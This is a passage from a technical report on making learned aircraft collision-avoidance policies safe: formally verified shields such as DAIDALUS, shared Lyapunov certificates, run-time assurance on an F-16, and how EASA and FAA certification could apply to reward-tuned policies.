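Stefani and colleagues say that the last reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination, but some of its exclusions are doubtful. The previous advisory affects what the system does next, and the ACAS Xu networks' bias towards it may have contributed to the overtaking failure that Bak and Tran found. Aircraft that are separating are not always safe. In one encounter that Lee and colleagues found, two aircraft had crossed in altitude and begun to separate when TCAS ordered them to cross again, which led to an NMAC. Restoring only the nine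 previous advisories would raise the number of combinations to about 688,000.

A combination counts as covered once a single test falls inside it, even if the system behaves incorrectly there. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety. Coverage also counts rare and common conditions equally, so 2.62% coverage could include most of ordinary traffic or very little of it. Engineers could estimate which is true by generating encounters from a traffic model and counting how many enter untested combinations. If 1% of encounters did, that share would be about four times the tuned Lincoln Laboratory agent's NMAC rate.

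## Controllers whose safety does not rest on the reward

Engineers who change a reward parameter and retrain the policy have to repeat their proofs and tests. They can avoid much of this work by placing a formally verified component between the policy and the aircraft to restrict the policy's actions. A proof that covers every action the component allows also covers every policy that chooses among those actions. A badly chosen reward may then cause a long detour, but it should not bring the aircraft too close to other traffic.

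Researchers call such a component a shield. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a rule that gives a set of allowed actions for each state. If the policy chooses an action outside the set, the shield replaces it with an allowed one. Some designs instead remove the disallowed actions before the policy chooses, as *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does at every step of training. The ACAS Xu safety nets also override a network, but only to make its output match a table.

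### Choosing among verified manoeuvres

NASA's DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) is software that helps the remote pilot of a drone stay "well clear" of other aircraft, which means much farther away than the distances that define an NMAC. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *DAIDALUS*, give the definition. With the default settings, two aircraft are no longer well clear if they are within 450 feet vertically and one of these is also true:

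- they are within 4,000 feet horizontally;
- their present courses will bring them within 4,000 feet, and a measure of the time left, called modified tau, is 35 seconds or less.

For two aircraft flying straight at each other, modified tau is

τ = (r² − D²) / (r c)

where r is the horizontal distance, c is the closing speed and D is 4,000 feet. At 10,000 feet and a closing speed of 400 feet per second, τ is 21 seconds, so the aircraft are no longer well clear if their altitudes are similar. At 200 feet per second it is 42 seconds, and they still are.

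DAIDALUS gives the pilot ranges of manoeuvres and leaves the choice to them. Balachandran, Bajaj and colleagues, in *A Learning-Based Guidance Selection Mechanism for a Formally Verified Sense and Avoid*, trained a neural network to make part of that choice on board the drone. Their system works as follows:

1. DAIDALUS extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines and checks whether they will stop being well clear within a set lookahead time.
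2. If so, it tries out manoeuvres in small steps, such as one degree of turn at a time. For each one it projects the drone through the manoeuvre and then straight ahead, with all other traffic flying straight. It marks the manoeuvres that lead to a conflict, and the rest are conflict-free.
3. The network receives the intruder's relative position and velocity. It outputs a probability for each of four types of manoeuvre: a change of track (direction over the ground), ground speed, altitude or vertical speed.
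4. The program draws a type according to these probabilities, and the drone flies the manoeuvre that DAIDALUS supplies for that type.
5. After the conflict, a path planner computes a conflict-free route back to the flight plan.

Previously, the user set one type of manoeuvre and the drone's software used it every time. The network that replaces this setting has 644 weights and biases, compared with about 1.6 million in the Lincoln Laboratory agent.

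The guarantee comes from step 2. NASA engineers wrote the DAIDALUS algorithms in the language of a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. One theorem states that the algorithm marks a step of turn as a conflict if and only if making that turn would cause a loss of well-clear status within the lookahead time. Balachandran and colleagues conclude that any manoeuvre from the conflict-free ranges is safe, whatever method selects it.

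### The reward and the tests

The reward arrives once, at the end of each simulated encounter:

R = −2000 × (worst severity of the loss of well clear) − 1000 × (largest deviation from the flight plan) + 1000 × (1 if the drone reached its waypoint, otherwise 0)

Training makes the types of manoeuvre that earned high rewards more likely and the others less likely. If deviation is in metres, like the other distances in the paper, the reward penalises a complete loss of separation as heavily as 200 metres of deviation when severity runs from 0 to 100, and only as heavily as 2 metres when it runs from 0 to 1. Few designers would accept either weighting in a system whose safety depended on the reward.

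In preliminary tests, Balachandran and colleagues shrank the protected zone to a cylinder with a radius of 20 metres and a height of 5 metres, and simulated one intruder at a time on a course that would enter it. They trained one network for intruders that would pass within 15 metres and another for those that would pass farther away. The first network chose a speed change when the intruder came from behind or the side, and a climb or descent when it came roughly head-on. For head-on intruders, the second network chose a turn, because a small one was enough. These choices are sensible, but the paper gives no failure rates and does not compare the networks with the old fixed setting.

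The head-on cases also reveal a gap in the guarantee. In those encounters the intruder entered the protected zone whatever speed change DAIDALUS prescribed, so the speed option was not conflict-free. The network could still select it, and only the reward discouraged it. The paper describes no step that removes a type of manoeuvre when it has no conflict-free values, though one would be easy to add because DAIDALUS already labels every range. Without that step, safety in these encounters depends on training, a dependence the design was meant to avoid.

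### Limits of the DAIDALUS guarantee

Even with that step added, the theorem assumes that other aircraft fly straight. An intruder flying at 200 feet per second and turning at 3 degrees per second will be about 1,900 feet to the side of its predicted path after 20 seconds, nearly half the 4,000-foot threshold. DAIDALUS recalculates as new positions arrive, so it can correct for the turn if a conflict-free manoeuvre still exists. According to NASA's documentation, the software does not filter or combine sensor data, so the host system has to supply good positions and velocities.

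In a tight encounter, there may be no conflict-free manoeuvre. DAIDALUS then searches for manoeuvres that return the aircraft to well clear soonest while keeping a smaller minimum separation. If it finds none within the lookahead time, it marks the whole range as a conflict, and the learned policy has no verified manoeuvre to choose from. The safety guarantee can therefore fail to hold in the most dangerous encounters.

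Each manoeuvre may be conflict-free when the system selects it, but the theorem does not show that a series of them will get the drone past the intruder. Balachandran and colleagues warn that an optimising selection method may fail to converge, for example by switching back and forth between options. *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) reports a similar problem in simulations of ACAS Xu. In some encounters, the drone oscillated and never passed the other aircraft. Whether this happened depended on the geometry of the encounter and the model of the remote pilot.

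The proof also concerns a mathematical model of the algorithms, not the code used in flight. Muñoz and colleagues ran the model and the code on 95 difficult encounters, and the two disagreed on less than 0.1% of the time steps examined. These tests are good evidence that the code is right, but they don't prove it.

### Controllers that share a certificate

Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, build the restriction into the actions themselves. Their learned policy flies a simulated four-rotor drone by choosing, ten times a second, among 81 ready-made controllers that differ in how strongly they correct errors in position and heading. The paper proves that the drone stays within set limits whichever controllers the policy picks, and in whatever order.

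It relies on a forward-invariant set, which is a set of states that a system never leaves if it starts there. Tsai and colleagues prove invariance with a Lyapunov certificate, a function V that measures how far the drone is from its planned path. If V cannot rise once it reaches some limit ρ, the states with V ≤ ρ form a forward-invariant set.

Here V has the form

V(z) = zᵀPz

where z lists 14 errors, such as those in position and velocity, and P is a fixed matrix that makes V positive whenever any error is nonzero. Under controller i, the errors change at the rate Aᵢz, plus a disturbance d that depends on how sharply the planned path changes. The certificate requires

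AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ⪯ −Q for every i

with the same P and the same positive definite matrix Q for all 81 controllers. It follows that

dV/dt ≤ −α‖z‖² + β‖d‖²

where α and β are positive numbers that are also the same for every controller. The first term pulls the drone back towards its path, and the second allows for the disturbance. If ρ is large enough, the first term is at least as large as the second everywhere on the boundary V = ρ, so V cannot rise there. Changing controllers does not suddenly move the drone or change its speed, so V does not jump at a switch either. The drone therefore stays inside the set even if the policy picks controllers at random, as it sometimes does during training.

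Certifying each controller separately would not be enough. Suppose that every second, controller A halves its own measure of error but triples B's, while B halves its own and triples A's. Either controller alone would bring the drone back to its path. But if the policy alternates between them every second, both measures grow by 50% every two seconds.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

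- The real drone behaves exactly like the model, with no delay in its sensors or controls.
- No control command reaches its limit, and the drone stays away from attitudes at which the equations that produce the commands break down.
- The planned path is smooth enough to keep d below a known bound.
- The drone starts inside the certified set.

"Safe" here means only that the 14 errors stay within their limits. A certified drone could still hit a wall if its planned path leads into one.

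When the simulation matched the model, the drone stayed inside the set in all 700 test flights, including some that began at 90% of the limit and some that switched controllers at random. The benefit of learning was small. The typical hovering error was 10.9 millimetres with the learned policy and 13.3 millimetres with a single controller from the middle of the range. In a wind of 2 metres per second, poor choices by the learned policy made the drone miss the arrival deadline in 18% of flights, while the single controller never missed it. No flight in that wind broke the physical safety limits.

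Sensor delay, which the proof does not cover, was more serious, and no policy stayed safe at 100 milliseconds. At 60 milliseconds, every flight using the certified controllers stayed safe. Tsai and colleagues also trained a policy on 81 other controllers, each stable alone but with no shared certificate of this form, and only 2% of its flights stayed safe at that delay. The certificate may not explain the difference, because the second set also covered a wider range of controller strengths and may have included some that tolerate delay badly.

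### Run-time assurance on an F-16

Run-time assurance lets a pilot or a learned policy command anything, but monitors the commands and intervenes when the aircraft approaches a limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe flight tests of such a system on a modified F-16. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre immediately, in this case a level 180-degree turn. The smallest safety margin along the predicted path, h, determines how much control the pilot keeps:

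command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here β is a positive number that designers tune. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot has almost full control. When h reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. A human pilot flew these tests, but the formula works the same way for a neural network's commands.

The aircraft completed all 14 test points in September 2024, even though the pilot was trying to break the limits. It stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace, but briefly exceeded its g-force limit by a fraction of a g. The team had controlled g-force only by capping the command. This would have been enough if the aircraft had responded as their simplified model predicted, but the real response overshot. A larger margin would fix this, though the system was already cautious in other ways,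 intervening earlier than necessary near the altitude floor.

### A shield based on predicted airspeed

Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, tested a statistical shield on a simulated F-16. A learned policy sets the throttle to hold a target airspeed. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that unfold over time, expresses the goal as

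G[T−10, T] ( |V − V_target| / V_target ≤ 0.05 )

G means "always", T is the end of the flight in seconds and V is the airspeed. For a target of 500 feet per second, the airspeed must stay between 475 and 525 for the last ten seconds. The logic also gives a margin, which is 0.03 if the largest error in that period is 2%. A negative margin means that the aircraft broke the requirement.

The shield predicts the airspeed a tenth of a second ahead with a linear formula, then uses conformal prediction to turn that prediction into a range. It finds the error that 70% of past predictions stayed within and extends the range that far above and below each new prediction. If the new data resemble the old, the range should contain the true airspeed at least 70% of the time. The shield then looks for a throttle setting that keeps the margin positive even at the worst airspeed in the range. If there is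 none, it takes the setting with the largest margin.

Each controller made 20 simulated flights under each set of conditions. The table gives the share of flights that met the requirement. The rate limiter is a simpler shield that only prevents sudden throttle changes.

| Conditions | Allowed error and period | No shield | Rate limiter | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5% for 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
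| Mild stress | 4% for 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate stress | 3% for 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong stress | 2% for 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

Under strong stress, the conformal shield succeeded in 19 of 20 flights. Its lead over no shield is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over the rate limiter, which had 15 successes, could be. The shield's result is also compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 25%. In a separate nominal test, the aircraft took 6.3 seconds to settle at a new airspeed with the conformal shield and 2.3 seconds without a shield.

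These results suggest that the shield helps, but they don't establish a probability that a flight will meet the requirement, although Beirami and Islam describe them as a strong probabilistic safety guarantee. The 70% figure covers only one prediction, a tenth of a second ahead, while the shield predicts six steps ahead by feeding each prediction into the next. If each step independently had a 70% chance of being within its range, all six would be within range only about 12% of the time. The figure also depends on conditions being like those in the calibration data, which came from unshielded flights in nominal conditions. Widening the range can allow for limited changes, but the paper does not report whether, or by how much, the shield widened it.

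### What the restrictions cost

A shield, or safety filter, need not make the policy worse at its task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained and used with a perfect filter can do as well in the long run as the best safe policy, provided the system starts in a state from which it can stay safe forever. A perfect filter blocks an action only if the action could take the system out of the set of all such states.

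Real filters usually block more than this. DAIDALUS rejects a manoeuvre that would be safe only if the drone followed it with a second one, and Tsai and colleagues' method rejects groups of controllers that have no shared certificate of the required form, even if switching among them is safe. How much a filter blocks also depends on its assumptions about other traffic. If an intruder might turn in any direction at any time, the set of states that are safe forever could be very small. Assuming that the intruder flies straight enlarges the set but weakens the guarantee.

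A filter can also fail to improve safety. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, simulated drones whose satellite navigation gave misleading positions. A learned policy kept the drones apart by changing their speeds. One filter checked each speed change against a hand-written safety condition, assuming the most dangerous positions consistent with the navigation error. It nearly always found a speed change that met the condition, but it did not measurably reduce NMACs, which Zongo and Wei defined as two drones passing within 100 metres. They think this is because the filter looked only one second ahead and disrupted manoeuvres that the policy had learned to carry out over many seconds.

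Giving the same worst-case positions to the policy and letting it decide worked much better. The average number of NMACs per simulated episode fell from 0.24 to 0.02. With accurate navigation, the average rose from 0.02 to 0.08, although that is only two NMACs versus eight in 100 episodes. This method has no guarantee of its own because it depends on the policy responding well. The action filter can offer a formal guarantee, but only for the condition it checks, and in these tests that condition poorly predicted whether the drones stayed apart.

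### Safe but unnecessary manoeuvres

Shields block unsafe manoeuvres but allow safe, unnecessary ones. If a policy like the Lincoln Laboratory agent had a shield, every advisory might be conflict-free, but the alerting penalty would still determine how often the agent alerted.

A guarantee about an advisory also means little if the pilot does not follow the advisory. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* used radar data from nine million flight hours to check how crews responded to TCAS. It classed 38% of resolution advisories as followed and found that crews did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way in 58%. More crews were complying 12 seconds after the advisory, but almost a third of advisories were still not flown correctly. If crews followed a perfect advisory 38% of the time and otherwise left the risk unchanged, it would remove only 38% of the risk. According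 to *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, the study did not examine why crews did not comply, so it does not show how much nuisance alerts contribute.

The DAIDALUS design avoids part of this problem because the learned policy acts only after DAIDALUS predicts a conflict. The reward affects which manoeuvre the drone makes, while the 4,000-foot and 35-second thresholds largely determine how often it makes one. Raising the 35-second threshold would make the system act earlier and more often, much as lowering the alert penalty would in ACAS X.

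## What aviation regulators accept, and what a reward-tuned policy must add

As of December 2026, aviation has no finished standard for certifying a policy trained by reinforcement learning. EASA has published draft guidance that covers the technique, but the committee writing the main industry standard for machine learning has left reinforcement learning for a later edition. The FAA evaluates new methods case by case. A company with a reward-tuned collision avoider would have to start from rules written for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labeled with the right answers.

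### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

EASA wants a general framework in place before it approves applications, while the FAA prefers to learn from applications and write general rules later. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the two approaches in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, so they have an interest in a single set of rules.

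The main idea in EASA's framework is learning assurance, a set of planned activities that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements and also work on inputs that differ from its training data.

EASA set out the details in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. At first it will accept only components trained offline by supervised learning, and none at DAL A or B. Issue 2 mentions reinforcement learning but does not fully address it. The left column of the table below gives some of EASA's expectations, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise them. The right column is an inference about what each would mean for a reward-tuned policy.

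| EASA's expectation for supervised learning | Counterpart for a reward-tuned policy |
|---|---|
| Datasets that suit the operational design domain, without critical gaps | An encounter model and simulator that suit it, and evidence of which states the agent visited in training |
| Complete, accurate and correctly labelled data | A reward function that grades each step correctly, since there are no labels |
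| Performance measured on independent data | Rates of NMACs, alerts and reversals in encounters that the search did not use |
| Quantified bounds on generalisation | Bounds that allow for the number of policies tried |
| A documented path from raw data to the final model | The same, including reward parameters, random seeds and any manual changes to the search |
| No loss of performance when the model moves to aircraft hardware | The same, with special attention to states where two actions have nearly equal Q-values |

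The expectation about data gaps is harder to meet in reinforcement learning because the agent's actions determine what data it collects. An agent that has learned to alert early rarely visits states in which an alert comes late, so its Q-values there are based on little recent experience. If a sensor fault hides an intruder until the last moment, the aircraft will enter those states.

Moving the network to aircraft hardware can also change its advisories. Suppose alerting and staying silent both leave a 5% risk of an NMAC, and the penalty for one second of alerting is 0.0000136, the lowest in the alerting example. The two Q-values are then close to −0.05 and differ by 0.0000136. If the hardware stores numbers in 16-bit floating-point format to save memory, the available values near −0.05 are about 0.00003 apart, so the two Q-values may round to the same number. The advisory then depends on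 how the program breaks ties.

EASA has also begun to turn its guidance into rules. Its proposed amendment NPA 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act (EASA, 2026). The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to AVweb, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to publish its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The terms of the rulemaking task, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on Issue 2, so the first binding rules may also contain little about reinforcement learning.

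On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning and extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. The announcement does not describe what an applicant would have to show about rewards, simulators or random seeds.

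A collision avoidance system could fall into more than one of EASA's categories. A system that issues advisories for a pilot to follow looks like Level 1, which covers assistance to people. A drone that flies the manoeuvre itself looks like Level 2 if a person supervises it, and Level 3 if a person has little or no chance to intervene. The same frozen policy could therefore face different requirements on an airliner and on a drone.

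### The industry standard

A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is writing a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, does for hand-written code. If European and US regulators both recognise it, a company could use the same evidence for both.

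*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides that the SAE International and EUROCAE committee showed to the FAA, describes a standard whose first issue covers only supervised learning, models that do not adapt in service, and DAL C and below. An applicant can't use the standard if the product's hazard assessment requires a level above DAL C. A second issue is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

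The committee had about 1,800 comments to resolve after its first ballot, and in August 2025 it hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's web page (EUROCAE's *WG-114*) still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The page also listed an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, due on 30 June 2027. If the committee waits for that analysis, the standard's second issue is unlikely to appear before the second half of 2027.

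Another barrier is that a learned collision avoider would probably need a DAL for which the committee has not agreed on guidance, even for supervised learning. If the system ordered a climb into another aircraft, it could kill everyone aboard both, so assessors would probably rate that failure as hazardous or catastrophic, which normally means DAL B or A.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a network's level to be lowered just because the network is a small part of a larger system. A design in which verified software removes dangerous manoeuvres before the learned policy chooses might justify a lower level, because a bad choice would then do less harm. The applicant would have to show this in the safety assessment of the whole aircraft system, including what happens when the verified software finds no safe manoeuvre.

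To fit the rules, an applicant could also train a second network to copy a reinforcement learning policy, but would still have to show that the original policy's advisories were correct. The second network would learn offline from labelled examples, so it would count as supervised learning, as do the ACAS Xu networks that copy the lookup table. However, its labels would be the original policy's advisories, and EASA expects applicants to show that labels are correct.

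### The FAA and the Collins cruise-level network

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in August 2024, draws its main technical distinction between "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, and "learning" systems, which continue to adapt. A policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen is a learned system, so this distinction does not exclude it. However, the FAA intends to start with low-risk uses and extend its methods as it gains experience.

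The roadmap also stresses that a system's designers are responsible for it. For a reward-tuned policy, someone must therefore be able to justify each penalty. An applicant could hardly justify the alert penalty by saying that the optimiser chose it.

Aviation authorities have accepted advisories that follow from tuned costs in ACAS X, but that precedent does not extend to learned policies that depend on a random seed. Although the FAA describes ACAS X as using "weighted risk models developed through machine learning", anyone with the model and the costs can recompute its table.

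The nearest thing to a precedent for a neural network is a much simpler product from Collins Aerospace, the avionics company where Cofer works. It uses a small network to recommend a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, and the function is rated DAL D.

Collins began with a paper that described the network, its intended operating conditions, the data and training procedure (including the company's choices of tools and parameters), and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, the document the FAA uses to settle questions that its standard guidance does not cover. The issue paper applies to this function and to several technical standard orders. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the network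 got no relief from the usual requirements on the grounds that it was only one part of a larger product.

An applicant using reinforcement learning could also propose an issue paper, and would presumably have to describe reward parameters where Collins described training parameters. But the cruise-level network replaces an existing algorithm, which provides a reference for checking the network's output. The Lincoln Laboratory agent has no such reference for climbs and turns together. A bad altitude recommendation also mostly wastes fuel, and the crew has time to reject it, whereas they have only seconds to respond to a resolution advisory.

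The FAA's research does not suggest that a general certification method is close. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, identifies collision avoidance as a promising application but finds that how to certify it is uncertain. It calls for new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

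### Six characteristics of a trained model

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them. The last column below is an inference about how each would apply to a reward-tuned collision avoider.

| Characteristic | FAA's meaning | Application to a reward-tuned policy |
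|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output in the data | No expected advisory exists for most states, so measured outcomes have to stand in for it |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain | Applies directly |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | Compare predicted Q-values with the rewards that follow in simulation |
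| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | Confidence intervals for the rates of NMACs, alerts and reversals |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | Applies directly, but covers only inputs |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Check which states the agent visited in training as well as which states the tests covered |

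The FAA uses "sensitivity" to describe how a finished model responds to small input changes, not how much results vary between training runs. An engineer might, for example, move the intruder by 50 feet and see whether the advisory changes. A network can pass this test in nearly every state even if retraining with the same rewards would produce a very different one. Of the three Lincoln Laboratory agents trained with identical rewards, the one that alerted in 92% of encounters could easily be the least sensitive, since a policy that almost always alerts has few states in which a small change would make it stop.

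A reward-tuned policy therefore needs separate evidence of how sensitive it is to reward parameters and random seeds, which none of the six characteristics covers. This omission matters less for a supervised network, because two networks that both closely match the right answers must also behave similarly.

### Proposals for reinforcement learning

Researchers have begun to extend existing assurance methods to reinforcement learning. Developers use AMLAS, a method from the University of York, to build a safety argument for a machine-learned component. The argument covers the component's scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The committee behind ED-324 drew on AMLAS. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a version for reinforcement learning.

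The paper starts from a weakness in the ordinary reward. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected total reward and takes no separate account of whether the decisions along the way are safe. Safe reinforcement learning adds constraints, which may take the form of limits on a cost or on the probability of an event. For a collision avoider, the problem could become

minimise A, subject to N ≤ d

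where A is the average number of seconds of alerting per encounter, N is the average number of NMACs per encounter and d is the highest acceptable value of N. A common training method turns this into a weighted sum,

A + λ(N − d)

and adjusts the weight λ as training proceeds. It raises λ while the policy has too many NMACs and lowers it when the policy is comfortably within the limit. If λ settles at 1,430, one NMAC counts as much as 1,430 seconds of alerting, and the best policy is the same as for an alert penalty of 0.0007 and an NMAC penalty of 1. The exchange rate is still there, but people choose d and the program works out λ. This is a real advantage for certification because d is a failure rate, which a regulator can compare with the rate of an existing system.

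But the limit applies to an average. With d = 0.001, a policy could fail in every encounter with an overtaking aircraft and still comply, provided those encounters made up less than one in 1,000 and it rarely failed in the rest. The average comes from simulation, so a program whose simulations produce few NMACs will adjust λ using noisy estimates.

Meeting the limit exactly may also require choosing between policies at random. Suppose the limit is an NMAC rate of 0.001, and one policy has a rate of 0.0008 while another has a rate of 0.0014 but issues fewer alerts. The mathematically best solution may be to use the safer policy in a randomly chosen two-thirds of encounters and the other policy in the rest. Designers who want the system to behave consistently would use the safer policy throughout and accept the extra alerts.

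Paul, Prince and colleagues, in a report for the FAA, use a more general approach called Overarching Properties, in which applicants argue from stated premises that a product has three properties. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people want. Correctness means that the product behaves as specified, and innocuity means that anything it does beyond the specification is harmless. They apply the approach to a system that lines an aircraft up with a runway and does not use reinforcement learning.

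This division suits reward-tuned policies. A program that computes a badly chosen penalty exactly as written satisfies correctness but not intent. An agent that drops its advisory for one second to avoid a reversal penalty may fail innocuity, because nobody specified that behaviour and it could confuse the crew. An applicant would need different evidence for each property, and a good score on the reward would not be enough for any of them.

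### Judging the process or the finished model

Regulators also disagree about whether to judge a model mainly by how developers built it or by what it does. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on development processes and too little on evaluating the deployed model. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a speaker from Collins Aerospace similarly argues that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses.

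The case for judging the process is that nobody can test every input to a network or to ordinary software. EASA adds that a machine-learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. If the training data leave out a type of encounter, a test set drawn from the same source will probably leave it out too, and only someone who examines the process is likely to notice.

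The case for judging the model is that good processes give less assurance for a neural network than for hand-written code, because no one can trace a network's weights to requirements. Some familiar checks are also less useful. Engineers usually measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, but a score of 100% means almost nothing for a neural network because a single test can exercise all of it.

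In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. EASA prefers that applicants not rely on the training environment and focuses on the fixed model that will fly. In its slides, the committee describes the draft standard as performance-based and treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or neither.

For reinforcement learning, the main safety claim has to rest on evidence about the finished model. The three Lincoln Laboratory agents came from the same process, and all three would have passed a flawless audit of it, including the one that alerted almost constantly. But engineers also need records of the process to interpret test results, because they can't tell from a network's weights how many other policies were trained. An NMAC rate of 0.0024 is weaker evidence of safety if it is the best result from hundreds of policies than if it comes from one policy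 tested once.

### An evidence list for a reward-tuned collision avoider

Neither regulator has published a complete list of evidence for this kind of system. The list below combines what they already ask of other systems with what the collision avoidance studies suggest is missing.

| Evidence | Already in regulators' expectations | Inferred from the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward terms | Design decisions must trace to requirements | Trace each penalty to a requirement and state the exchange rate it implies |
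| Record of the search | A documented path to the final model | Include rejected settings, discarded runs, manual changes and changes to the scoring weights |
| Seeds and nearby values | None for training choices; the FAA covers sensitivity to inputs | Retrain with new seeds and with slightly different penalties |
| Held-out tests | Independent data, suitable measures and bounds on generalisation | Fix the encounters, weights and pass marks before testing |
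| Proofs on the frozen policy | EASA is exploring formal methods as a means of compliance | Derive the properties independently of the reward |
| Changes after approval | Control of model versions, and an impact analysis when the hardware or software platform changes | Treat any retraining as a new policy |
| Monitoring in service | Recorded data for monitoring and accident investigation | Record the Q-values as well as the advisory |

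Most of these items need few new techniques. For example, investigators could use recorded Q-values to tell whether an advisory was a clear choice or a near-tie. The rest of this section works through the less familiar items with hypothetical numbers.

### Tracing a penalty to a requirement

Suppose pilots and controllers agree that a 20-second manoeuvre is justified when it lowers the probability of an NMAC by at least two percentage points. With an NMAC penalty of 1 and no discounting, the alert penalty should be 0.02 / 20 = 0.001 per second. With a discount factor of 0.95 per second and an NMAC 20 seconds away, it should be about 0.00056. The trace therefore has to include the discount factor and the length of the manoeuvre. It also has to include who agreed to the two-percentage-point threshold.

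If tuning then raises the penalty to 0.0011, the reward implies a threshold of about four points instead of two. The higher value may only be compensating for an error in training, much as the tuned ACAS Xo logic used a smaller collision zone than the one its designers cared about. The applicant should not simply rewrite the requirement to match. They could keep the two-point requirement, explain why the training penalty differs, and show by measurement that the trained policy alerts at about the right level of risk.

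### Checking neighbouring settings

Training at nearby penalties shows whether the reward is controlling the policy as expected. As before, let N be the average number of NMACs per encounter and A the average number of seconds of alerting. A policy that is optimal for an alert penalty c has the lowest possible value of N + cA. If policy 1 is optimal for penalty c₁, policy 2 is optimal for a smaller penalty c₂, and policy 2 alerts more, then

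c₂ ≤ (N₁ − N₂) / (A₂ − A₁) ≤ c₁

The fraction is the number of NMACs avoided per extra second of alerting. If it were above c₁, policy 2 would outperform policy 1 under policy 1's own penalty. If it were below c₂, policy 1 would outperform policy 2 under policy 2's own penalty.

For example, an applicant trains one policy with a penalty of 0.001 per second of alerting and another with a penalty of 0.0005. The first averages 0.0030 NMACs and 4 seconds of alerting per encounter, and the second averages 6 seconds of alerting. If both are optimal for their own penalties, the second must average between 0.0010 and 0.0020 NMACs. If it averages 0.0026 instead, its total cost is 0.0026 + 6 × 0.0005 = 0.0056, while the first policy would cost only 0.0050 at the same penalty. The applicant can then conclude that training failed to find the best policy for the second reward, even without knowing what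 that policy is.

The check needs a large test. With 500,000 separate encounters for each policy, the standard error of the difference in NMAC rates would be about 0.0001, small enough for this example. If training used discounting, N and A must be discounted the same way. Penalties for other events, such as reversals, must be added to N.

A policy that fails the check may still be safe, but nobody can predict its behaviour from its penalties, so the trace from requirements to reward is little evidence that the policy meets those requirements. Repeating the check with several seeds would show whether the failure was a single unlucky run.

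### Recording every policy tried

A log of rejected policies may look like paperwork, but a bound on generalisation depends on it. Suppose engineers test K policies on the same n encounters and submit one that has an NMAC in a share p̂ of them. If they chose the K policies before the test, they can be at least 95% confident that the submitted policy's true rate p satisfies

D(p̂, p) ≤ ln(K / 0.05) / n, where D(p̂, p) = p̂ ln(p̂ / p) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂) / (1 − p))

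or that p is below p̂. D measures how surprising the observed share would be if the true rate were p.

A policy with 120 NMACs in 50,000 encounters has an estimated NMAC rate, p̂, of 0.0024. If it was the only policy tested, the upper bound on its true rate is about 0.0030. If it was one of 441 tested, the number that the Lincoln Laboratory team trained, the bound rises to about 0.0035. An applicant who did not record how many policies were tested could not calculate the bound.

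Even 0.0035 would be too optimistic after a surrogate search, because the formula does not allow for an optimiser that uses earlier results to choose later settings. A single test on held-out encounters avoids the problem and brings K back to 1.

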